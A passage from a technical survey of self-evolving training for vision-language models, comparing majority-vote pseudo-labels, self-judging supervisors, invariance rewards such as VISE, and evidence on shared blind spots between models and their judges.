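The newer Qwen3-VL-8B did not collapse. Its score rose from 53.38 to 57.37 percent with the full system and still reached 56.19 without the supervisor. Even with no checks, about 30 percent of its questions were still valid and correctly labeled late in training. Slowing the switching lowered its score by 1.7 points, more than removing the supervisor did. Most of these differences are small, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs, so the ranking of the components by effect is less certain than the older model's collapse.

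### Why imperfect labels can still help

Qwen3-VL-8B improved even though most of its generated questions were invalid or had wrong labels. Xu and colleagues give three reasons why self-evolving training can tolerate such errors. One is that the majority answer is better on average than a single answer, which is the usual argument for voting.

They also suggest that a question can be useful even when its label is wrong. When they read the solver's responses to flawed questions, they often found sensible intermediate steps, such as locating objects, comparing them and reasoning about their positions. Practicing these steps might help the solver with other questions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and the reward doesn't single out the sensible steps.

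Their last reason is that the supervisor and the skill balancing remove enough of the harmful examples. The benchmark results support this, but they also show that the tolerance has limits, because the older model did collapse.

### A supervisor with the solver's weights

The supervisor and the solver are the same network, so the supervisor may approve the solver's mistakes. Xu and colleagues chose this design because it needs no extra model and because they think a model that answers questions should also be able to judge whether questions and answers are acceptable. They didn't let the questioner judge its own questions, so that it couldn't raise its reward by becoming more lenient.

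To test the supervisor, Xu and colleagues had a separate model, Qwen3.5-Plus, judge the questions and labels generated during the Qwen3-VL run. The supervisor caught about 90 percent of the examples that Qwen3.5-Plus marked as invalid or wrong (its recall). Of the examples the supervisor rejected, Qwen3.5-Plus also marked about 70 percent as bad (its precision). Neither figure clearly worsened during training, which suggests that the solver was not becoming more lenient as a judge. They accept the lower precision because generating more questions is easy, while a bad example can harm the solver.

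How much the supervisor helps at these rates depends on how many of the examples were bad to begin with. If half were, then out of 100 examples it would reject 45 bad ones and about 19 good ones. Of the 36 it kept, 31 would be good, up from half before filtering. But if 70 percent were bad, the supervisor would do no better than rejecting examples at random, which would also give a precision of 70 percent.

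The audit also counts invalid questions and wrong answers together, although sharing model weights probably matters much more for wrong answers. A model may recognize that a photograph doesn't show how much a suitcase weighs, even if it can't estimate the figure itself. But "How many mugs are on the table?" is a valid question, so the supervisor must decide whether the label, 2, is correct. If it also mistakes the sugar bowl for a mug, it will approve the label. A supervisor could reach 90 percent recall by catching nearly all the unanswerable questions while missing most errors of this kind.

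Qwen3.5-Plus belongs to the same family as the model it audited, so the two may misread some images in the same way. The audit also didn't cover Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that collapsed without a supervisor.

A separately trained judge would be more independent but would count as external supervision. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the starting model, kept frozen. The current model proposes questions, and the frozen model rewrites them to be harder, answers them, and discards those that are ambiguous, unanswerable or no harder than before. The current model then learns by imitation to write and answer the remaining questions. Because the questioner gets no reward for disagreement, training doesn't push it to confuse the solver.

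For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two rounds raised the average question quality score from 0.26 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines GPT-5.4's ratings of how much looking and reasoning each question requires with a measure of how much the questions about one image differ in meaning. Average accuracy in answering questions rose from 65.9 to 66.9 percent. In a test on the three-billion-parameter version, training on questions that had not been rewritten or filtered reduced their variety from 0.28 to 0.26, while rewriting and filtering raised it to 0.35.

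Liang and colleagues also tested whether better questions help when the answers come from a much stronger model. They trained the smaller model on questions written by either its original or its improved version, and GPT-5.4 answered both sets. Average accuracy was 61.9 percent with the original version's questions and 63.3 percent with the improved version's. Nearly all of the difference came from one test of three-dimensional perception. So better questions seem to have some value apart from their effect on label accuracy.

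A frozen model can't become more lenient as the solver changes, but it keeps every mistake it started with. Liang and colleagues didn't compare it with a filter that changes during training, so their results don't show which is safer.

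## Answers that agree without using the image, and rewards for looking

Suppose a photograph shows green bananas, and the questioner writes, "What color are the bananas?" Most text about bananas describes them as yellow, so a VLM can guess "yellow" without the image. A model's language prior is what it would guess from the wording alone. If four rollouts answer "yellow" and one answers "green", the majority vote picks "yellow", and training penalizes the only rollout that used the photograph.

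The model misread the picture when it took the sugar bowl for a mug, but it can answer the question about the bananas without looking at it. Answering from the wording produces very consistent answers because every rollout has the same question. This habit can also be hard to notice. If the bananas happen to be yellow, the pseudo-label is correct and label accuracy looks fine, even though the model didn't use the image.

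### Evidence that models look too little

In *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*, Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026) argue that EvoLMM, iReasoner and VisPlay can produce answers that agree without using the image. Most of the EvoLMM team worked on the paper, so they are partly criticizing their own method. In one example, a skateboard rests on a metal ledge, but an earlier self-evolving method calls the ledge a ramp.

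Their broader evidence comes from benchmark scores. EvoLMM raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy by 3.59 points on ScienceQA but lowered it by 2.73 points on OK-VQA, whose questions about photographs require outside knowledge. It also lowered the model's CIDEr score for describing photographs from COCO, a large image collection, by 0.70. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same picture.

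However, EvoLMM trained on charts and diagrams, which alone might make it do worse on photographs. Venkatraman and colleagues reply that the captioning losses persist across model sizes and that the choice of images can't fully explain them, but their own results don't support this. On the four-billion-parameter model, EvoLMM raised the COCO score by 3.18 and the score on TextCaps (captions for images that contain text) by 3.75. On the largest model, iReasoner improved all four captioning scores. Training EvoLMM on photographs would be a fairer test, but they don't report doing this.

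A VLM converts an image into tokens, which it processes along with the text tokens. As it generates each new token, every layer assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. Venkatraman and colleagues also measured the share of attention that went to image tokens while models described 100 COCO photographs. After training with their new method, VISE (Visual Invariance Self-Evolution), the average share was 2.84 percent higher in the two-billion-parameter model and 2.56 percent higher in the four-billion-parameter one. The increase was mainly in the middle and later layers.

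This comparison covers only the untrained model and VISE. It shows that VISE increased attention to the image, but not that training for agreement had reduced it.

### What attention can and cannot prove

A low share of attention on the image is a reasonable warning sign. According to *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), answer tokens in leading VLMs give only a small fraction of their attention to image tokens. But a higher share doesn't prove that the model used the image correctly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that models often attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly.

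The share of attention that goes to the image depends on which tokens researchers count. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) excludes the tokens before the image because they often absorb attention whatever they contain. It also tests whether a low image share predicts that a model will follow misleading text.

A more direct check is to change the image and see whether the answer changes. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) removed a substantial fraction of the image tokens and found that scores on a widely used hallucination benchmark barely fell. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the details of the image. They also found that a model's internal support for the correct answer can weaken before the answer changes, so testing only final answers can miss some of the damage.

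Venkatraman and colleagues conclude that increasing attention to image tokens is "both necessary and sufficient" for broad improvement. Their experiments can't establish this because none of them changed attention while keeping everything else the same.

### How VISE rewards looking

VISE changes the image in a way that should have a predictable effect on the model's output, then rewards the model if its output changes accordingly. It doesn't reward agreement between repeated answers, and it needs no true answers. Researchers call this an invariance reward because the relation between image and answer should still hold after the change.

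In each training step, the model writes a short description of a prominent object in an unlabeled photograph, such as "the red car in the center". It then gives the coordinates of a box around that object, each on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

For the geometric reward, the program flips the picture horizontally, crops it, or slightly rotates, resizes and shifts it. Because the program knows the exact change, it can calculate where the original box should end up. The model draws a new box on the changed picture from the same description, and the program compares the two:

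R_geo = (GIoU(B_proj, B_new) + 1) / 2

GIoU(B_proj, B_new) = I / U − (C − U) / C

B_proj is the calculated box and B_new is the model's new box. I is the area where they overlap, U is the total area they cover, and C is the area of the smallest upright rectangle that contains both. Generalized intersection over union (GIoU) is 1 for identical boxes and approaches −1 for small boxes that are far apart.

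Suppose the model's box around a mug runs from 100 to 300 horizontally and from 400 to 600 vertically. After a horizontal flip, the box should run from 700 to 900 horizontally. If the model draws it from 750 to 950 with the correct vertical coordinates, I / U is 0.6, there is no gap to penalize, and the reward is 0.8. If the model repeats the old coordinates, GIoU is −0.5 and the reward is 0.25.

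The semantic reward tests whether the model notices that the evidence has gone. The program heavily blurs the area inside the original box and leaves the rest of the picture alone. It then asks the model whether the object is clearly visible, once with the original picture and once with the blurred one:

R_sem = 1 if the answers are yes and then no, and 0 otherwise

The total reward is the average of R_geo and R_sem. VISE uses REINFORCE with a running-average baseline, as EvoLMM does, and a KL penalty that gets stronger when the model drifts too far. The update applies only to the coordinates of the original box. The object descriptions and the yes-or-no answers affect the reward, but training doesn't reinforce them directly.

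### VISE's results

Venkatraman and colleagues trained on 4,000 unlabeled COCO photographs for 4,000 steps. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-2B with each reward alone and with both. The first two columns are CIDEr scores and the others are percentages. "Invented objects" is the share of objects mentioned in captions that do not appear in the picture. POPE is a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

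| Training reward | COCO | TextCaps | Invented objects | POPE | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.54 | 22.20 | 13.21 | 89.01 | 79.42 |
| Geometric only | 26.37 | 27.42 | 11.86 | 89.29 | 80.18 |
| Semantic only | 35.53 | 38.52 | 9.06 | 89.86 | 81.94 |
| Both | 38.39 | 41.86 | 8.21 | 90.03 | 83.61 |

With both rewards, the CIDEr score rose by 16.85 on COCO and 19.66 on TextCaps, and the share of invented objects fell by 5.0 points. Most of the improvement came from the semantic reward. The captions still covered about 72 percent of the objects present, so the model didn't reduce its errors just by mentioning fewer objects.

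Some of the CIDEr gain may come from a change in style, because CIDEr is sensitive to phrasing and length. METEOR, another score based on human captions, rose by only 1.11 points on COCO, from 26.31 to 27.42. Accuracy rose on all 12 question-answering benchmarks, with gains ranging from 0.17 points on VQAv2 to 4.19 on ScienceQA.

The reduction in invented objects was 1.0 point with four billion parameters but only about 0.4 with eight or 32 billion. Captioning scores still rose substantially in the larger models. Over three runs of the eight-billion-parameter model, the COCO score averaged 38.49 (standard deviation 0.67), up from 29.01 before training. The POPE gain of 0.41 points was smaller than the spread between runs. Training on photographs from another collection, Objects365, gave almost the same results, so the gains don't depend on using COCO images.

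In a control experiment, the team replaced the reward with a random number between 0 and 1 and kept the images and training procedure the same. The smaller model's COCO score stayed at 21.38, and the eight-billion-parameter model's stayed at 29.12. This is good evidence that the rewards caused the gains, since training on the same images with random rewards had no effect. The experiment doesn't show how learning to write better box coordinates improves captions.

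### Errors that pass both tests

Neither reward checks whether the object is named correctly. Suppose the model describes the sugar bowl as "the mug with a lid". It draws a box around the sugar bowl and moves the box correctly when the picture is flipped. Asked whether the mug with a lid is visible, it answers yes for the original picture and no for the blurred one. The model earns close to the full reward and still counts the sugar bowl as a second mug. In the same way, "the yellow bananas" could pass as a description of green ones.

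The rewards also don't require a precise box. A box around the whole picture stays in the same place after a flip, so R_geo is 1. Blurring the whole picture hides the object, so R_sem is also 1. Venkatraman and colleagues recognized that large, stable boxes could earn a high geometric reward and added the semantic reward partly for this reason, but that reward doesn't penalize size. The better captions suggest that the model didn't learn to do this, although the benchmarks test captions and answers, not boxes.

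A model could pass the blur test without recognizing much. It is instructed to answer no if the object is "too blurred/obscured", so it may only need to detect that part of the picture is blurry.

VISE can also penalize a correct answer after a flip. If a photograph contains two mugs and the description is "the mug on the left", a flip moves the other mug to the left. The correct box now goes around that mug, but VISE rewards a box around the original one. The instructions for writing descriptions don't rule out "left" and "right". With flips as the only geometric change, the COCO score was 33.84, lower than the 35.53 from the semantic reward alone. The flip-only run apparently included the semantic reward too, since the geometric reward by itself reached only 26.37. Penalized correct answers may explain the lower score, but one run per setting can't confirm this.

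### Checks that also use true answers

*Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a method that pairs each change to the picture or question with a rule for how the correct answer should change. A horizontal flip swaps left and right, a vertical flip swaps top and bottom, and reordering multiple-choice options changes the correct letter.

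If a mug is to the left of a sugar bowl, the answer should change to "right" when the image is flipped horizontally. A model that answers from the wording alone will tend to give the same answer both times and fail the test. This makes flipping more useful for exposing a language prior than repeated sampling or rewording, where the answer should stay the same. SAGE also uses some changes that don't affect the correct answer, such as converting the image to grayscale, and these lack this advantage.

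SAGE uses true answers. For each rollout, it adds a consistency bonus to the usual rewards for accuracy and format:

r_cons = 0.3 × (share of answers to the changed version that match the rule)

If the model gets both answers backwards, saying "right" for the original picture and "left" for the flipped one, the answers still fit the rule and earn the full bonus. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. When true answers are available, the accuracy reward still favors the correct pair, but without them both pairs would earn the same reward.

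SAGE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 74.2 to 77.2 percent on CV-Bench and from 29.5 to 44.5 on MindCube, both tests of spatial reasoning. These gains don't isolate the effect of the consistency bonus because the ablation has no run with the accuracy reward alone.

Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2026), in *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training*, check the model's description of the image separately from its answer. The model writes a caption, then its reasoning, then a conclusion. An outside network scores how well the caption matches the image, and a text-recognition program compares the caption with any writing in the picture. The model then learns to imitate responses that pass this check and reach the correct answer. In a later stage, it retries questions where the caption passed but the answer was wrong, using the caption as a guide.

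This method therefore uses both true answers and external models. Its ablation shows that checking answers alone is not enough. When the filter also checked captions, LLaVA-v1.5-7B's score after the first stage rose from 49.76 to 60.66 percent on language questions and from 62.42 to 69.45 percent on commonsense questions. In one example, models trained with only an answer check identified a camera and inferred a job interview, while the model from Sharma and colleagues identified a suitcase and answered correctly. The caption check can probably still miss small errors, since "two mugs" and "one mug" may match a picture almost equally well.

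In *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's written description of an image contains enough information to answer the question. In their method, Vision-SR1, the model describes the image, reasons and answers. It then answers again using only the question and its description. It gets one reward if the first answer matches the true answer and another if the second does.

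For the photograph of the table, the description "two mugs" would lead to the answer 2 and earn no reward, because the true answer is 1. If the label came from a majority vote for 2 instead, the same description would earn the reward. Even with true answers, the test can't detect a question that needs no image. If the bananas are yellow, the model can name their color correctly after an empty description, and that description earns the reward. Some other systems drop questions that the model can answer without the image.

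Adding the description reward raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B over eight benchmarks from 57.7 to 58.8 percent. Li and colleagues also measured how often the model answered correctly even though another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, couldn't get the answer from the first model's description. They report that the average rate of these shortcuts fell from 7.9 to 6.7 percent. The whole fall came from MathVerse, where the rate dropped from 15.5 to 4.7 percent, while the average over the other seven benchmarks rose from about 6.7 to 7.1 percent. For the three-billion-parameter model, they report a fall from 7.6 to 5.6 percent, but the individual scores average about 5.7 without the description reward and 5.8 with it. The evidence for higher accuracy is therefore clearer than the evidence for fewer shortcuts.

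### Checks without true answers

A VLM may mention a dining table in a long description of a living room, then correctly answer "no" when asked, "Is there a dining table in the image?" *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses such contradictions as a training signal. The model writes three descriptions of a picture, and a program turns each object they mention into a yes-or-no question for the same model. DPO training then favors the description with fewer "no" answers. The method uses no ground-truth answers, although GPT-4 extracts claims about attributes and relations from the responses to a second set of questions.

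Han and colleagues manually checked 100 short questions for each of two models. When LLaVA-v1.5-7B denied that an object was present, it was right 94 percent of the time. Its denials were right less often for relations between objects (77 percent) and for attributes such as color and number (80 percent).

On the AMBER benchmark, the share of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's descriptions with at least one hallucination fell from 36.4 to 10.3 percent, though the starting figure is 29.4 percent in the ablations. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved much less, from 26.6 to 25.2 percent.

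A description can also get fewer "no" answers by making fewer claims. To test this, the team required the preferred description to contain at least as many claims as the rejected one. With this requirement, the share of pictured objects that LLaVA-v1.5-7B's descriptions covered rose from 50.2 to 57.8 percent, but the share of descriptions containing hallucinations rose from 10.3 to 25.9 percent. Much of the original improvement therefore seems to have depended on allowing preferred descriptions to make fewer claims than rejected ones. Even so, the original method reduced coverage only slightly, from 51.0 percent in the untrained model to 50.2 percent.

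*TTRSD* (2026) addresses language priors more directly, also without using true answers. It compares how likely each token of a response is with the real image and with a blank one, then keeps a fixed proportion of the tokens that depend most on the image. If "yellow" is almost as likely with the blank image, it is a poor candidate to keep. The pseudo-labels come from voting across several views of the image, and according to the paper, they may be unreliable when all the views lead to related errors.

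That limitation matters for the sugar bowl, which may look like a mug in every view. Han and colleagues' short questions have the same weakness, because a model that describes two mugs may also say yes when asked whether there are two. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the model's limited ability leaves many hallucinations undetected, and their trained model still failed to count the oysters in a photograph.

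## Using the model as its own judge

A solver that mistakes a sugar bowl for a mug might still catch the error when asked to check a finished answer. Several methods therefore have the model, or a copy of it, grade responses, and use the grades in the reward. RISE's supervisor does something similar when it filters questions and pseudo-labels. *When Models Judge Themselves* (Wu et al.) instead uses a judge to adjust the reward of every rollout.

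### A frozen judge

Before training, Wu and colleagues copy Qwen2.5-VL-7B and freeze the copy's weights. The original acts as the solver and makes eight attempts, called rollouts, at each question. The copy acts as the judge and reads the image, the question and each rollout. It grades the rollout from 0 to 1 on the correctness of its answer (50 percent of the overall score), the quality of its reasoning (30 percent) and its use of the image (20 percent). A rollout without a clear final answer in the required format scores 0. The judge has no answer key, so its grade for correctness is only an estimate.

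A program converts the overall score s into a multiplier:

g(s) = 1 + 0.2 × σ(s − 0.95) − 0.2 × σ(0.40 − s)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The reward for rollout i is

R_i = p_i × g(s_i)

where p_i is the share of the eight rollouts that gave the same answer. A response that breaks the format rules loses a further 0.5.

The two coefficients of 0.2 keep the multiplier between 0.8 and 1.2. With these settings, it only ranges from about 0.94 for a score of 0 to 1.03 for a score of 1, because σ changes slowly over such a short range of scores. Among rollouts with the same answer share, the highest-scored one therefore receives at most about 10 percent more reward than the lowest-scored one.

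### When the judge can overturn a majority

Suppose the solver answers the question about the mugs eight times. In the best case, the judge gives a score of 1 to every rollout with the correct answer (1) and a score of 0 to every rollout with the wrong answer (2). Each cell in the table gives the reward for a wrong rollout, then for a correct one. The last column shows what the rewards would be if the multiplier actually reached its limits.

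| Votes for 2 (wrong) and 1 (correct) | Agreement alone | Published settings | Multipliers of 0.8 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.47, 0.52 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 4 and 3 | 0.50, 0.38 | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.40, 0.45 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.63, 0.38 | 0.59, 0.39 | 0.50, 0.45 |
| 6 and 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.70, 0.26 | 0.60, 0.30 |

With the published settings, the judge can break a tie but can't reverse even a four-to-three majority. It could reverse only a closer vote, such as 11 to 10, which is impossible with eight rollouts. If the multiplier reached its limits, the judge could overturn four to three but not five to three. A real judge would rarely give scores as extreme as 0 and 1. A wrong answer with convincing reasoning could score 0.5, which would give a multiplier of 0.98.

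So if the judge improves training, it probably does so mainly by distinguishing between rollouts that share an answer. In the bar-chart example, it might rate the rollout that read every bar correctly above the one that reached the same count through two misreadings. Even a small difference in rating matters under ordinary GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it. A unanimous group produces no update under a plain vote, but it would produce full-sized advantages if the multipliers differed by one percent.

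### Normalizing rewards within the group

The full method replaces GRPO's usual advantage with

A_i = R_i − log Σ_j exp(R_j)

This is the logarithm of q_i = exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j), which turns the rewards of a group into shares that sum to 1. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences between rewards stay small.

Suppose the correct answer is 1, but a group has four votes for 2, three for 1 and one for 3, and the judge scores only the correct rollouts above 0. The advantages are about −2.01 for each rollout that answered 2, −2.09 for each that answered 1 and −2.36 for the one that answered 3. All are negative because each is the logarithm of a share below 1. The update as printed therefore makes every sampled response less likely, but reduces well-rewarded ones slightly less. Over many samples, a shift that affects all responses equally roughly cancels out, though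 it may help to keep the answers varied.

Wu and colleagues argue that this normalization moves the model toward the shares q and preserves several plausible answers. Their derivation doesn't fully support this, because it weights each response by log q, and maximizing the average of log q would put all the probability on the best-rewarded response. Even if the model reached q, the wrong count in this example would have a total share of 54 percent, up from 50 percent of the votes.

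### Why the score has limits

An accurate judge could overturn any majority answer if its raw score were the whole reward. Wu and colleagues tried this reward and found that training became unstable and responses grew noticeably longer. They explain that scores aren't comparable between questions, so a few high-scoring rollouts can dominate the updates and pull the model toward the kinds of responses the judge scores highly. As the model changes, errors in the judge's scores have a larger effect.

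GRPO's usual normalization already removes much of the difference in scale between questions, so the risk of judge errors seems the better reason for limits. A judge that mistakes the sugar bowl for a mug would give wrong rollouts the higher raw score even when most of the group had counted correctly. The limits protect a correct majority from such errors, but they also prevent an accurate judge from correcting a wrong majority.

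### What the judge adds

The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different rewards. DynaMath tests whether a model can still solve a problem when its details change.

| Reward | MathVision | DynaMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 | 20.3 | 22.65 |
| Answer share | 25.2 | 20.5 | 22.85 |
| Judge's score | 27.3 | 21.1 | 24.20 |
| Majority vote | 27.5 | 21.4 | 24.45 |
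| Majority vote and judge | 28.4 | 22.7 | 25.55 |
| Answer share and judge | 30.1 | 23.7 | 26.90 |
| Answer share and judge, with the new normalization | 30.9 | 24.2 | 27.55 |

The answer share alone had almost no effect and the judge alone added about 1.6 points, but together they added more than 4. That is a large effect for a multiplier that changes rewards by a few percent. It fits the idea that the judge mostly ranks rollouts with the same answer, though no experiment tests this directly. The MathVision subset has only 304 problems, so the full method's 3.4-point lead over majority voting there is about ten problems.

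The full method raised the model's average score on five benchmarks from 34.6 percent to between 37.0 and 37.9 percent, depending on the training set. Scoring the rollouts made training take 1.4 times as long as it did with majority voting.

The method also improved six other starting models. Each cell gives accuracy in percent on MathVision, then on DynaMath.

| Starting model | Before training | Majority vote | Full method |
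|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 12.8, 6.8 | 9.6, 4.2 | 16.3, 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.5, 18.2 | 21.3, 19.1 | 24.8, 21.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 20.8, 23.6 | 22.8, 23.7 | 25.6, 26.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0, 48.2 | 51.7, 46.8 | 53.5, 50.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 47.8, 38.6 | 48.2, 37.2 | 50.4, 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 38.6, 35.2 | 40.2, 37.1 | 43.4, 38.9 |

Majority voting lowered both scores of the weakest model, the expected result when most answers are wrong. But it also lowered both scores of Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest model on these tests, so low starting accuracy can't be the only cause.

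Wu and colleagues also tracked the entropy of the solver's next-token probabilities. On the MMR1 training questions, entropy fell sharply under majority voting but stayed higher with the full method. The full method also made responses less likely to collapse in length, which can happen in this kind of training.

Even so, the model's answers became somewhat less varied after training with the full method. Averaged over MathVision and DynaMath, the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers was correct was 57 percent before training, 54 percent after training with the full method, and 48 percent after training with majority voting.

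The judge also reduced side effects on other tasks. Training on GeoQA geometry questions by majority vote lowered ChartQA accuracy from 85.7 to 82.6 percent, while the full method raised it to 86.3 percent.

### Agent0-VL: a judge with tools

A judge that can run a calculation or zoom in on part of a picture has more to go on than its first impression. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0-VL*, give one VLM the roles of solver and verifier and let it use such tools in both. The solver works in several steps and may run Python code or crop the image. The verifier then gives each step a score from −1 to 1, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short critique, and it may call tools again to check the facts. Most of a step's reward comes from

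tool reward + score × confidence

with a penalty that keeps the two roles from drifting apart. If the verifier's confidence falls below 0.7, it proposes a correction and the solver redoes that part, at a small cost in reward. As written, the rule depends on confidence alone, so a step that the verifier is certain is wrong gets a low reward but no repair.

In the mug example, the verifier could crop the picture around the sugar bowl and check it again. This might reveal the missing handle, but the verifier could also mistake the bowl for a second mug and become more confident in the error. Running code is a stronger check because the result of a calculation doesn't depend on the model's judgment, although the numbers the model reads from the image still do.

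Agent0-VL raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over seven benchmarks from 58.3 to 65.6 percent. On a slightly different set of eight benchmarks, the average rose from 57.3 percent to 60.5, 63.6 and 65.5 over three rounds. The starting score on MMMU is 58.6 percent in one comparison and 50.6 in the other, so the gain on that test could be 2.5 or 10.5 points. The full system averaged 59.4 percent across the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.5 without repair and 53.1 without tools. The untrained model averaged 50.3.

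Liu and colleagues describe the training as free of external rewards, but the preparation for it relied heavily on outside help. The model first imitated about 200,000 worked examples written by GPT-5 and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It then had two passes of reinforcement learning with external correctness signals, followed by one pass in which it rewarded itself. After imitation alone, the model scored 51.8 percent on mathematics, so most of the gain came later, but no experiment separates the effect of the self-rewarded pass from that of the two before it.

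Agent0-VL took some of its reinforcement learning problems from MathVerse, MathVista, WeMath and ChartQA, which are also among its test benchmarks, and doesn't explain how training and test questions were kept apart. Its results are good evidence that tools help a VLM reason, but weak evidence about what a model can achieve by judging itself.

### Several signals in one reward

Another way to avoid relying on a single measure is to combine several. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains*, describe SR-MCR, which scores each response on five properties:

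- how close the reasoning is in meaning to the final answer
- how many words the two share
- how little the reasoning repeats itself
- how well the things it mentions match regions of the image
- whether each step follows from the one before without contradicting it

The reward is a weighted average, R = Σ_k λ_k s_k, where s_k is the score for property k, scaled from 0 to 1, and λ_k is its weight. A property gets more weight the more reliable it seems, judged by how stable its score is or, optionally, by how well the score correlates with accuracy on a small labeled set. A further factor reduces the reward for responses that the model found very predictable. Zhang and colleagues intend this factor to bring the reward for overconfident responses close to zero, but with their example settings the factor never falls below about 0.38.

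SR-MCR raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over six benchmarks from 74.8 to 81.4 percent. The MMMU score rose from 50.3 to 67.6, which accounts for more than 40 percent of the total gain. The average fell to 78.1 without the score for coherent steps and to 78.5 without the score for matching the image. Removing any one of the other three scores lowered the average by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

Separately trained networks compute most of the signals, including one that detects objects and one that compares image regions with words. The signals are therefore less internal than the name suggests, and they count as external supervision by the definition used here. It is unclear whether the main results needed labels. Zhang and colleagues define the first two properties by comparing the reasoning with the model's own answer, but they also write that the method drops both when no reference answers are available.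 The method can also use the reward to choose among several sampled responses at test time, which could account for part of the improvement.

A response that counts two mugs because it mistakes the sugar bowl for one could still do well on all five properties. Its reasoning would support its answer, its steps would follow from one another, and the word "mug" would match the region around the sugar bowl reasonably well. Adding signals helps only if at least one of them detects the mistake.

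### Do the judge and the solver share blind spots?

Like RISE's supervisor, Wu and colleagues' judge may approve the solver's mistakes. They found such cases, which they call "incorrect consensus." One question asks for the area of a tilted quadrilateral whose corners divide the sides of a 9-foot square into lengths of 3 and 6 feet. The correct answer is 3² + 6² = 45 square feet. Both before and after training, the solver assumed the quadrilateral's sides were 6 feet long and answered 36.

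They also compared the judge with the vote on a batch of geometry questions. Before training, the vote was correct on 36.3 percent of the questions and the judge on 40.2 percent, so the judge got some questions right that the vote got wrong. After training, the figures were 48.6 and 50.3 percent, and the two picked the same answer on 73.8 percent of the questions. Since the vote was right on only 48.6 percent, the two must have agreed on a wrong answer for at least a quarter of the questions, and the judge can't catch the vote's errors on those.

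The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives evidence for this. When a model mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, the researchers asked the same model whether the object was there, and deleted it from the caption if the model said no. The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 49.0 to 36.0 percent. But the researchers asked only about objects they already knew were invented, so the result doesn't show how often the model would deny that real objects were there.

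In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that VLMs trained with reinforcement learning had more trouble checking answers than producing them. They sampled four or eight answers from each model, then compared a majority vote with letting the model choose the best answer. The vote was more accurate in 19 of 20 comparisons. Hiding the image while the model chose improved its choices in ten comparisons and worsened them in nine. Some models tried to solve the problem again instead of choosing, so their poor results partly reflect a failure to follow instructions. Still, the models chose about as well without the image, so they can't have been checking the answers much against it.

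These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. Checking whether a clock is present is a much smaller task than describing a room, and the model does it without the surrounding text that made a clock seem likely. But to judge whether "2" is the right number of mugs, the model has to count them again. A narrower question, such as whether the object on the left has a handle, might expose the error, but the model would first have to identify that object as a possible source of the error.

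A judge can also overlook a mistake that it would not make itself. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had VLMs judge pairs of answers that people had already compared, in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. Removing the image lowered the judges' accuracy by less than five points. The judges tended to prefer the more informative answer, and on one benchmark their accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when that answer was the wrong one. In one example, a judge preferred an answer that invented a park's name, although the same model, when asked directly, correctly said that the picture didn't show the name. The preference for informative answers might help explain why responses grew longer when Wu and colleagues used the judge's score alone.

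Models also tend to overrate their own writing. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score one another's image captions, then adjusted for caption quality and each judge's strictness. All 12, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, favored their own captions. This preference should partly cancel out within a group of rollouts from one solver. However, Koyama and colleagues suspect that the preference arises because models favor text they find probable. If so, a frozen copy of the solver would tend to favor the solver's most common answer, which already wins the vote.

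Asking the judge in several different ways helps only up to a point. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-3B check its own answers and retry those it rejected. Accuracy on a general question-answering benchmark ranged from 47.2 to 52.4 percent depending on the wording of the checking prompt, and no wording was best on every benchmark. Results got worse as the model wrote more of its own checking questions. When separate models replaced the self-check, larger judges generally gave better results.

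Zhu and colleagues also derive a limit on what averaging can achieve. If K prompts give scores that are right on average, each with an error variance of at most σ², and ρ bounds the correlation between their errors, the expected squared error of the average is at most

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

With ρ at 0.8, averaging five prompts lowers this bound only from σ² to 0.84σ², and no number of prompts can bring it below 0.8σ². The assumption that scores are right on average is also optimistic. If the judge misidentifies the sugar bowl as a mug under every prompt, averaging doesn't help. Zhu and colleagues' method trains the judge on true answers, which can correct such errors but requires labels.

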